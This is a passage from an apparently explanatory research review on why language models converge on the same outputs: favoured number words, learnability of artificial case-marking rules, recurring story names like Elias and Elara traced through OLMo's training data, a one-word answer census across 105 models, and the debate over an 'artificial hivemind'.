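The arithmetic suggests why. In this language, 1,101,101 numbers begin with "one", and only the number one itself ends there, so the model should stop after an initial "one" about once in 1.1 million cases. But stopping after "one" is often correct later in a number, as in "forty one". If training on such numbers leads the model to stop after an initial "one" once in 100,000 cases, it will produce the number one about eleven times too often.

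Counting how often each number appears on its own in the training data would not predict this preference, because all the numbers are equally common. The preference must come partly from how the model applies what it learns in one context to another, but which numbers it favours depends on the data. Ranga and colleagues rely on the close match between the favoured numbers and how often those numbers appear inside other numbers. A researcher could test the cause directly by giving the number one a different name when it stands alone and seeing whether the preference disappears.

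### Artificial case marking

Researchers can also add different versions of a rule to copies of a corpus and compare how well models learn each one. Some languages mark a subject or object only if it has a certain property. Hebrew, for instance, puts "et" before definite objects, such as "the student", but not before indefinite ones. Languages with such rules usually mark the less typical case, such as definite objects (objects are more often indefinite), and they mark objects far more often than subjects.

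In *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) added artificial markers to a corpus of English film subtitles (about 184 million tokens). They made 18 versions of the corpus, each with a different marking rule, and trained one small GPT-2 model on each. One rule marks the object if it is a living thing, so "the boy" is marked in "The doctor helped the boy", but "the book" is unmarked in "I read the book". The inverse rule marks "the book" instead. "Preference" here means that models learn one rule more accurately than another. They measured accuracy on 1,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the marker was present.

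On rules that depend on a single noun, models averaged about 85% accuracy when the rule marked the less typical case and 68% when it did the inverse. They learned rules for marking objects only slightly better than rules for marking subjects (79% against 74%). The models shared the human tendency to mark unusual cases, but had at most a weak version of the tendency to mark objects rather than subjects. They almost always identified the correct position for a marker, so their errors were about when to use one.

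The 17-point gap looks like a bias of the learner, because a rule and its inverse require the same distinction between nouns and use the same English sentences. But the marker is also much rarer under one rule than the other. Marking living objects affects 11% of the relevant clauses, while the inverse rule affects 89%. Across the 18 corpora, models did worse on rules that changed more sentences (a correlation of −0.56). This link largely disappeared among the six most successful rules, but six are too few to be conclusive. English may also have contributed to the gap, because it already marks the less common form in some cases, for example by adding an ending to plurals but not singulars.

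The scoring method may also have favoured the rules with rare markers. Deng and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token, which can favour the longer option, as it did with "Brussels sprouts". If a six-token sentence without a marker averages −3.33 and the model gives the marker a probability of 20%, adding the marker raises the average to about −3.06. The test would then record a preference for the marked sentence, although the model is four times as likely to leave the marker out. Such errors are probably more frequent under the inverse rules, where the marker is so common that the model may give it a high probability even where it is wrong. Repeating the comparison with total log-probabilities would show how much of the gap remains.

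The result is evidence that models learn some of these rules more easily than others from English text, but the learner alone may not explain the difference. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models lack the human preference for objects because that preference comes from conversation and language history, which next-token prediction doesn't capture. With one seed per rule, however, the five-point difference between objects and subjects could be due to chance.

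### Scale, leftover evidence and cost

Most of these models learned from about 100 million words or less, and the results may not hold for larger models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and found that they depended more on direct evidence. The researchers removed the sentences that show one of four grammatical patterns, such as "anymore" after a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). At the two largest corpus sizes, accuracy on three of the four patterns fell to about chance or below. With 5.6 billion tokens, for instance, accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

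Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether models trained on small corpora succeeded by generalising or by learning from word combinations that the filters missed. They cite an experiment by Oba and colleagues in which models learned the grammar of invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. However, a filter for "anymore" may remove most sentences that contain the word, so a low score could also mean that the model has barely learned the word. The study also used only a single seed.

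Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, provide stronger support for the role of indirect evidence. They studied models with 67 million parameters, using influence functions, which estimate how a model's preference would change if a particular training sentence were given more weight. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and trained new models. This lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The drop was larger than with random removal for all 15 patterns and all five starting points.

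Many of the influential sentences shared part of the structure in question, and some were very close to direct evidence. For example, one pattern concerns words like "themselves" after a subject that contains a relative clause ("patients who ..."). One sentence that the researchers counted as indirect evidence also used "themselves" to refer back to its subject and lacked only the relative clause. The line between direct and indirect evidence therefore depends on how the researcher defines the filter. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters missed.

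Their experiment required 270 models and about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. The dative study needed 33 training runs, which took only 11 hours each because the models are so small. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed. If the dative models read their corpus about 20 times, training a model with 7 billion parameters on the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 would take about 150,000 times as much computation. A single run would take more than 1.5 million hours on the same processor, and a proper comparison needs several runs. To study an assistant, the researchers would also have to filter the post-training data and repeat post-training.

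Small models may still be a useful guide to large ones. Dai and colleagues cite research finding that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways. But they also cite evidence that the training sentences that most influence larger models share fewer words with the test sentences. A filter that finds most of the relevant evidence for a small model may therefore miss more of it for a large one.

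## Names and stock characters in generated stories

A request for a story leaves the model to choose almost everything, including the setting and the characters' names. For the OLMo models, researchers can investigate where those choices come from by searching the published training data for the words that the stories repeat. Training new models on edited text would be a more expensive way to find out.

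Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Another model extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings from the 20,000 stories. Hamilton and Mimno then selected a core of 11 words from those that at least two models had used, using a statistical method to stop where further words added little coverage.

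At least one of the 11 words occurs in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six are professions, such as clockmaker and librarian, and each occurs in less than 7%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Press reports often exaggerated these figures. According to VICE's *The Strange Case of Elias Thorne*, Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in nearly two-thirds of the stories. IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) reports that a lighthouse keeper named Elias Thorne appeared in 88% of them. Both figures are too high, because the name Elias occurs in at most 26.5% of the stories. The two-thirds comes from a figure of 66.6% for stories with "some combination" of "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper". These words'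 individual shares add up to 125.8%, so at most 62.9% of the stories could contain two or more of them, and the 66.6% must include stories with only one. The study has no figure for "Elias Thorne", because Hamilton and Mimno told the model they used for extraction to leave out surnames.

The models also have less in common than the 88.3% suggests. The table shows how often four of the words occur per million words of each model's stories.

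| Model | Elias | Mara | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 48 | 3 | 9,012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10,752 | 0.5 | 153 | 3,868 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 899 | 10,718 | 110 | 1,328 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 893 | 85 | 6,626 | 1,959 |

All four models often write about lighthouses, but each of the three names appears mainly in one model's stories, and Claude hardly uses any of them. Whatever explains the shared setting may therefore not explain the names.

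### Searching the training data

"Elias", one of the core words, is rare in published fiction, which suggests that the models are not copying such fiction. Hamilton and Mimno searched 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021 and found the name 2.7 times per million words. The generated stories used it about 900 times as often. Of 272,600 amateur stories posted on Reddit, only 50 contained "Elias" and three contained "Elara".

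Hamilton and Mimno then trained a classifier to find fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining text, about 3.9 billion documents, and in its post-training data. They compared the rates in this fiction with those in all four models' stories combined, but OLMo's stories alone are a fairer comparison because the training data are OLMo's. All figures are per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories | OLMo's own stories |
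|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

OLMo uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as the stories in its post-training data do, and "lighthouse" about 190 times as often.

Frequency may still have influenced the names. OLMo uses "Elara" more than "Elias" and "Elias" more than "Mara", which matches their order in the post-training stories and reverses their order in pretraining fiction. The log-odds of "Elara" over "Elias" rise from 0.7 in the post-training stories to 2.0 in OLMo's own, and those of "Elias" over "Mara" rise from 0.9 to 2.4. Both grow by a similar factor, roughly as they would if OLMo sampled names from the post-training frequencies at a temperature of about 0.37. But three names are too few to establish such a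 rule, and the rates count every mention, so a name that a story repeats often weighs more. Sampling this way could make "Elara" dominant only if it was already one of the most common names in the post-training stories, and Hamilton and Mimno don't report whether it was.

The classifier adds some uncertainty. In a test with equal numbers of fiction and non-fiction books, it found 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of the books it labelled as fiction were non-fiction, so it mislabelled about a third of the non-fiction. If only one document in ten were fiction and the error rates stayed the same, about three quarters of the documents labelled as fiction would be mislabelled. Most web pages are probably easier to distinguish from a novel than a non-fiction book is. Even rates four times as high as those measured would be far below the rates in OLMo's own stories.

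Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contain a core word. The share differs by stage:

| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference data (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(The counts by stage add up to 3,010, slightly less than the published total.)

The rise is only weak evidence that the later stages favour such stories, because SFT still supplies more than two thirds of the core stories and the stages use different requests. In one collection of tasks with several constraints, the share is 20.4%. For the preference data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers, but DPO does little or nothing to promote a name that is equally common in the rejected answers. Counting those too would show whether "Elara" is more common in the chosen answers.

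Containing a core word is also a poor sign that a story is about a lighthouse, since the list includes "baker" and "mayor". At most 1.4% of the human stories on Reddit contain a core word, based on the sum of the published counts for each word. The 3.0% in the SFT data is only about twice this upper bound for ordinary amateur fiction, although differences in story length could affect the comparison.

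### Why the cause is still open

The counts rule out the possibility that OLMo writes about lighthouses and Elara because a similar share of its training stories does. But OLMo could still be reproducing how often they appear in answers to similar requests. Most of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and many are fan fiction, for which the user has presumably already chosen the characters. Suppose only 2,000 of the 78,958 stories answer a request as bare as "Write a story", and 1,200 of those contain a core word. The share among all stories could still be 3.9%, but core words would appear in 60% of the answers to requests like the researchers'. Hamilton and Mimno found that core stories were particularly common in generic fiction, which would include such answers. Sorting the stories by how much the user specified would test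 this explanation.

The trace also covers only one of the four models, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. The source of "Elias" in Gemini, the model that uses it most, therefore can't be traced. Hamilton and Mimno think it likely that all current models have trained on similar preference data. IBM reports a more specific hypothesis, based on 166 WildChat conversations with Elias in the lighthouse style. Models trained on these conversations may have spread the pattern when developers used those models to write new training data. This could explain why different companies' models share a setting. It explains less well why GPT-5.4 Mini prefers "Mara", and it doesn't explain why ChatGPT was writing about Elias in the first place.

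Hamilton and Mimno suggest why so few stories could have such a large effect. Many of the post-training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content. If alignment training teaches a model to avoid both, the model may fall back on the harmless stories that remain, and a gentle story about a lighthouse keeper is among the safest of these.

This is a guess, and the authors leave it to future work. They did not measure how many of the other 75,905 stories are also harmless. If tens of thousands are, avoiding risky content would explain why OLMo doesn't write fan fiction, but not why it chooses lighthouses over other safe subjects. One test would be to remove the core stories from the post-training data, repeat the training and see whether another equally narrow set of stories takes their place. Another would be to leave the stories in and remove the training against risky content.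 General explanations of why post-training reduces variety, which don't depend on safety, might also apply.

### Do first names and surnames belong together?

The character who became known outside research is Elias Thorne, a lighthouse keeper. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) reports that the software engineer Daniel May found almost no Google searches for the name before late 2025 and a sharp rise in early 2026. By then the name had also appeared on self-published books.

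A full name can be common for two reasons. The model may prefer the combination, or it may prefer the first name and the surname separately, so that they often meet by chance. To distinguish these, a researcher can calculate how often the two would meet if the model chose them independently:

expected count = *N* × (share of the first name) × (share of the surname)

where *N* is the number of names in the sample. A count well above this means that the two names attract each other. (Pointwise mutual information makes the same comparison on a logarithmic scale.)

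The list in Voss's *AI Names* makes this calculation possible. Voss noticed that Claude kept suggesting the surname "Voss" for characters, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a novel's protagonist, a spaceship pilot and several other characters, 100 times each. The table shows the results of the test for five names.

| Name | Role | First name | Surname | Expected together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
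| Elena Voss | protagonist | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 7 |
| Elara Voss | protagonist | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Mara Chen | protagonist | 13 | 19 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Elena Chen | protagonist | 40 | 19 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Kira Voss | spaceship pilot | 66 | 40 | 26.4 | 31 |

"Elena Voss" appears more often than expected, but the evidence is weak. If someone shuffled the 100 surnames at random among the first names, seven or more of the ten Vosses would be called Elena about 5% of the time. The list contains dozens of combinations, so a few should look this unusual by chance. The evidence is much stronger for "Mara Chen", which appears 11 times, a result that fewer than one shuffle in 20 million would produce. "Elena Chen" never appears, although "Elena" and "Chen" are the most common first name and surname in the list. That would happen in about one shuffle in 65,000.

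"Kira Voss" is by far the most common of the five names, but it appears only 17% more often than expected. It is common mostly because "Kira" and "Voss" are each popular names for pilots.

The preference may also be for part of a name. Of the 40 surnames after "Elena", 16 begin with "Mar", such as Marchetti, Marsh and Marquez, compared with only one of the other 60 surnames. A model writes a name token by token, so Claude may often choose "Mar" after "Elena" and then complete it in different ways. Counting whole surnames would miss most of this pattern.

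The test needs some variation in the names. When Voss asked for a software developer, Claude answered "Marcus Chen" all 100 times. The expected count if the first name and surname were chosen independently is also 100, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the full name from separate preferences for "Marcus" and "Chen". A researcher could ask for a developer called Marcus and for one with the surname Chen, and see whether the other name stays the same.

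The names must also come from the same request. Combining the developers with the pilots gives 200 names, of which 33% have the first name "Kira" and 20% the surname "Voss". The expected count for "Kira Voss" falls to 13.2, and the observed 31 makes the two names look strongly linked only because both suit pilots and neither occurs among the developers.

The same calculation works for two characters in one story. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models for pairs of characters, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" together in 23% of its answers. Independent choices would produce this figure if each name occurred in 48% of the answers, but if each occurred in 25%, the two would almost always appear together. Brzozowski and Chung also found the couple on seven independently produced AI-generated web pages, on subjects from fiction to healthcare.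 If such pages enter the training data of later models, a preference for the couple could become a frequency echo even if it did not start as one.

### How names change with the request

In Voss's other lists, Claude's favourite name varied with the role. All 100 women living in York were called Eleanor, and 99 of the 100 men were called Thomas. Plumbers were mostly called Frank or Mario, and none had the surname Chen. Travelling wizards had names such as "Aldric Wandermere" and "Erasmus Wanderwind", which Claude apparently formed from the word "travelling" in the request. A test of software developers alone would have wrongly suggested that Claude has a single favourite name for all roles.

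Outside stories, models use common names more often. In *The Paradox of Stochasticity* (2025), three models produced 889 structured fictional records, in which 68% of the first names were "John" or "Jane" and 70% of the surnames were "Doe" or "Smith". These are standard placeholder names in English, so a model would learn to expect them in a sample record. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) gave models an academic authorship task, in which they often invented authors. A program estimated the ethnic mix of the invented surnames, which largely matched that of real authors across 1.9 million papers, although DeepSeek produced Korean names 1.8 times as often as expected. Models can therefore reproduce the overall mix of names fairly well when the context calls for realistic ones.

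The results differ again when the request supplies the names. In *Characterizing Bias* (2025), models chose from lists of 20 Taiwanese and Mainland Chinese names, and most models' choices had no significant relation to the names' online popularity. This result may depend on which measure of popularity the researcher uses, as with the American first names that Blumer and colleagues tested.

The largest comparison of names in stories covers 20 models and four languages. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, asked for stories that included five given objects or ideas, shown as a list of words or as pictures. They measured concentration as the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

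*C* = Σ *c*(*c* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *c* is the number of characters with a given name, *N* is the number of all named characters, and the sum covers every name. On average this was 7.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest value, 18.8%, and its most common name was again "Elias", so that preference doesn't depend on a completely bare request.

The names that models favour in stories rarely match the names that parents choose. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in official name registers. In French, "Léo" led both lists, but it made up 16.6% of the characters and 0.7% of births. Some favourites are specific to one language. Gemma 3 27B used "Tiber" 67 times in its English stories and never in its Spanish or French ones. If the model preferred the name in all contexts, its use would be more even across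 languages.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The ratio is this large more because the name is rare in human text than because Gemma uses it often. If a name makes up one word in a thousand of a model's stories, the ratio is 1,000 when people use it once per million words and 100,000 when they use it once per hundred million. The paper also found that overused words are similar within a family of models and differ between families, which suggests that each developer's data or training methods affect which words its models overuse.

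Banning a model's most common names doesn't restore variety. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model to avoid its top 20, total concentration fell by about 5 percentage points, but new favourites appeared. "Hemlock" replaced "Tiber" in Gemma's stories, and "Veyra" replaced "Elias" in Ministral 3 14B's. The share of English characters with a name from the US register fell from 52% to 20%, so the models had largely switched to invented or very unusual names. The ban also changes the request. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names it called 78 of them "Zorvath" and 73 "Zephyrine".

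Changing the procedure worked much better. The researchers had the models write each story with placeholders for the names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. A program then drew one set according to these probabilities. Concentration fell from 7.3% to 0.8% without any list of forbidden names. The models could evidently produce many other suitable names, so the strong preference for "Elara" or "Elias" results partly from the usual procedure, in which a model chooses one name while writing.

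For Qwen 3.5 9B, concentration was 13.5% when the request listed the five objects in words and 1.4% when it showed them as pictures. For Gemma, it was about 9% either way. Letting models reason before writing did not reduce concentration in any of the four families tested.

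## One-word answers to open questions

One-word answers are easier to compare than stories, because a story involves many choices. The prompt "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." has hundreds of correct answers, but the model makes only one choice, so two answers either match or they don't. Parikh's *One-Word Census*, the source of the "serendipity" result, contains 95 questions of this form and a request to pick any word. In its third version, from October 2026, 105 models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and include Chinese models, small open models and models tuned to play characters.

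Parikh asked each question in a new conversation, requested a temperature of 1 and sent no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). A program then converted the answers to lower case, merged plurals and spelling variants, and compared them by exact match. This left 78,348 valid answers.

### Scoring an unusual answer

The census measures how unusual an answer is by its surprisal among the other models:

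*s*(*a*) = −log₂ [(*n*(*a*) + 1) / (*N* + *V*)]

Here *n*(*a*) is the number of times the other models gave answer *a*, *N* is the total number of answers they gave to that question, and *V* is the number of different answers in the whole panel. The formula leaves out the scored model's own answers because a model that repeats an odd word eight times would otherwise make that word look common. Adding 1 to each count keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

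The models gave 816 answers to "Pick a word", with 122 different words. "Serendipity" appeared 372 times and "lantern" 24 times. If one model gave each of these words once among its eight answers, the other models gave 808 answers, including 371 of "serendipity" and 23 of "lantern". The surprisal of "serendipity" is then −log₂(372/930), or 1.3 bits, and that of "lantern" is −log₂(24/930), or 5.3 bits. A word that no other model gave would have a surprisal of 9.9 bits.

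A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Each additional bit means that its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

### Favourite answers and shared second choices

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked for a desert, the models named the Sahara 99% of the time. They named Orion as a constellation in 97% of responses, and oak as a tree and hammer as a tool in 95% each. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses. The models agreed least when asked for a virtue, and their most common answer, "honesty", made up 23%.

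When models didn't give the most common answer, they usually agreed on the second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple. Asking for something unusual increased the variety but produced a new favourite. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for "a fruit", they named four different fruits. When asked for "an unusual fruit", they named 12, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

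The most common answer had an average share of 64% among the 87 models from major developers and 56% among the other 18, so small or weak models do not explain the agreement.

The one-word limit could have caused some of the agreement, so Parikh repeated the questions without it and took the first answer that each reply settled on. Without the limit, oak's share went from 94% to 95%, apple's from 83% to 84%, and rose's from 93% to 85%. The main exception was people's names. The most common painter was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it, presumably because Picasso is better known by a single word. The ranking of the models changed more than their shared favourites (a rank correlation of 0.58), so a model's score depends partly on the format.

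### How much the models differ

The scores range from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for the small open model Phi-4. The geometric mean probability of a model's answers among the other models was about 50% for Opus 4.5 and about 2.5% for Phi-4. Models tuned to play characters averaged 2.50 bits, while models from the leading US developers averaged 1.54.

A model can score high because it consistently gives unusual answers or because its answers vary widely. Claude Fable 5 is an example of the first, since it named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit all eight times. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, is an example of the second, with conventional favourites but many other answers as well. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 to 0.94, the lowest in the panel. This check works only for some models, because 47 of the 105 showed no drop in variety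 at the lower temperature and probably ignored the setting.

Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning switched on and off. They averaged 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without it. Some of the agreement in the census therefore depends on how companies configure their models.

The models share favourite answers but are still easy to tell apart. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, and attributed new answers to the model most likely to have given them. With one answer to each of 40 questions, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Much of the information was in the rarer answers. On 66 of the questions, accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when the method used only each model's favourite answer.

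The favourites were also stable. When 14 of the models answered again weeks or months later, they had the same favourite for 89% of the questions. Adding the instruction "You are Ava, a friendly assistant" made models 9 to 16 percentage points harder to identify, so even an irrelevant instruction affects some choices.

Parikh also found that a model may receive more text than the question. When he sent Grok 4.7 a single line, the company charged him for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for the same line sent to GPT-4o, so some text he couldn't see evidently came before his line. "No system prompt" therefore means only that the researcher didn't send one, and hidden instructions may explain some of the differences between models.

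### Word frequency and the favourite answers

To test whether models just prefer common words, Parikh ranked all the answers in each category by their frequency in English. The answer models gave most often ranked first in only 14 of the 96 categories. For instance, "potato" is about three times as common in English as "carrot", but models chose "potato" in only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers and "carrot" in 92% of them.

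The modal answers had an average share of 63%. If a model chose words at random, with each word's chance proportional to its frequency, that average would be 12%.

The gap between 12% and 63% does not by itself rule out frequency as the explanation, because post-training might exaggerate differences in frequency, as a low sampling temperature does. OLMo's character names showed a pattern of this kind. But exaggeration would keep the options in the same order, so the most common word would still be the top answer. In 82 of the 96 categories, the top answer was a different word.

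The test may understate how well frequency explains the models' answers. The candidates in each category include every answer that any model gave, and the counts combine all the meanings of a word. Parikh argues that both features favour the frequency explanation. The first does to some extent, because it excludes common words that no model gave, but the second can do the opposite. If a single model named "file" as a tool, the word's many other uses would probably place it above "hammer", and the category would count against the frequency explanation. Repeating the test with only the five or six most popular answers in each category would reduce this problem. The problem doesn't affect the example of "carrot" and "potato", since neither word has this ambiguity.

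Within categories, models tended to give more common words more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Parikh concludes that frequency affects which answers are available and that something else determines which one a model gives.

That other influence could still be a word's frequency in the relevant context, since vocabulary lessons, quizzes and lists of examples may well mention carrots first. The census is strong evidence only against the explanation that models echo overall word frequency. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) mentions a preliminary analysis in which frequency in the pretraining corpus alone also did not predict which metaphors a model favours.

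### Comparison with people

Psychologists have long asked people similar questions to find out which examples of a category come to mind most easily. According to *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, the most widely used results are from Battig and Montague, published in 1969 after they asked 442 US students for examples of 56 categories. Parikh used a 2004 update, which gives the share of people who named each example first and has 20 categories that match his.

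The models agreed more than people did in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers.

| Category | Answer | Models | People, first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation | doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

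The last row shows one reason people can agree with each other more than models do. Most of the students named their own country. The models had no such reason to prefer one, and their answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

Differences between the two procedures could affect the size of the gap. People listed as many examples as they could, and only the first is counted here, whereas the models were asked for a single word. Someone starting a long list has little reason to choose the first item carefully. The participants were also US undergraduates from about 2004, and a more varied group would probably have agreed even less.

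The choice of categories also affects the comparison. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* classes only 15 of Battig and Montague's original 56 categories as abstract. Models often have a strong favourite in concrete categories such as trees and tools, and answers in Parikh's 20 shared categories are more concentrated than in the census as a whole. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models agree more than people do about familiar concrete things, but it provides little evidence about categories such as virtues or smells.

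Pooling the answers could also distort the comparison, since each model answered eight times and each person contributed only their first answer. Parikh therefore gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. Nearly all the models' votes (92%) went to answers that at least one person also gave.

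However, models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of these 14 categories. People's first answers are a rough guide to how such questions are answered in conversation. If models had learned those answers and exaggerated the most popular one, the top answers should match more often. Models could still be repeating written text, which may contain different examples from those that students think of first.

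### The same questions at different stages of training

Parikh also asked open models the questions at several stages of training, with 20 answers per question. The table shows the average surprisal of their answers relative to the panel of 105 models and, in brackets, the share that matched the panel's most common answer. Tülu 3 is an open assistant built on the Llama 3.1 base model.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
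|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

All three models moved towards the panel's answers by far the most during SFT. Part of this shift is unrelated to preferences, because a base model often doesn't answer the question at all, which makes its surprisal too high.

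To separate preference from the ability to answer, Parikh read the probabilities that each model gave to the panel's most common answers, about six per category. The base models gave the modal answer the highest probability in 56–68% of the categories, compared with 17% for guessing. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the preference grew stronger, with the modal answer's share of these answers' total probability rising from 0.44 to 0.58.

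The favourites in most categories therefore seem to come from base training, and SFT strengthens them and teaches the model to give them as answers. Fortier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about metaphors. However, OLMo's base models may already have learned some of their favourites from assistant-style text in their training data.

Ranking the same six or so answers by frequency would show how much better the base models' rankings are than a simple frequency list. The frequency test's result of 14 out of 96 is not a fair comparison, because that test included every answer and this one included only about six.

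"Serendipity" followed a different pattern from "oak". Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times at each training stage. The base model never chose "serendipity". It was the most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. The two smaller models never gave the word in 50 tries per stage, but a word with a true rate of up to about 6% could easily fail to appear in that many tries.

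A search of OLMo's training data found a possible source for "serendipity". The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of these teach the model to use software tools and include a simulated tool that returns random words. The tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. Although the overall count did not make it plausible that the model was echoing word frequencies in its training data, the count in this more relevant context does. Parikh suggests testing the connection by training a model with and without these examples.

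Even if that test succeeded, it would explain only part of the panel's preference. The finished OLMo model answers "serendipity" 2% of the time, compared with 46% for the panel. Whatever makes the word common in other models' answers had little effect on OLMo, or OLMo's later training removed that effect.

Later training can also move a model away from the common answers. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but they score 1.61 and 3.23 bits, and their favourite answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. About two thirds of the gap in scores disappears at a requested temperature of 0, so the newer model differs mainly in how widely it samples.

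### The dispute over convergence in longer answers

The census supports a broader claim that language models give similar answers to open questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 real user requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. Exact matching doesn't work for long answers, so the study compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts have nearly the same meaning.

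For 79% of the requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8 to one another. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. For comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is too easy to beat. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score far above 0.2 even if they express different ideas. The researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how they separated the ideas.

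Some convergence remained after this correction. In the original experiment, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that the models' metaphors for time formed two main clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original answers, 90% contained a river and only 3% involved weaving. Of 750 answers from newer models, 80.5% contained a river. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than it suggested. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, which made it an unusually favourable case for showing that answers are alike.

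A strong preference for rivers is less remarkable if people share it, and "time is a river" is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using an existing collection of volunteers' answers to 390 requests in 13 languages. They gave the same requests to 23 open models. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Switching models therefore produced more variety than asking one model again, but less than asking another person.

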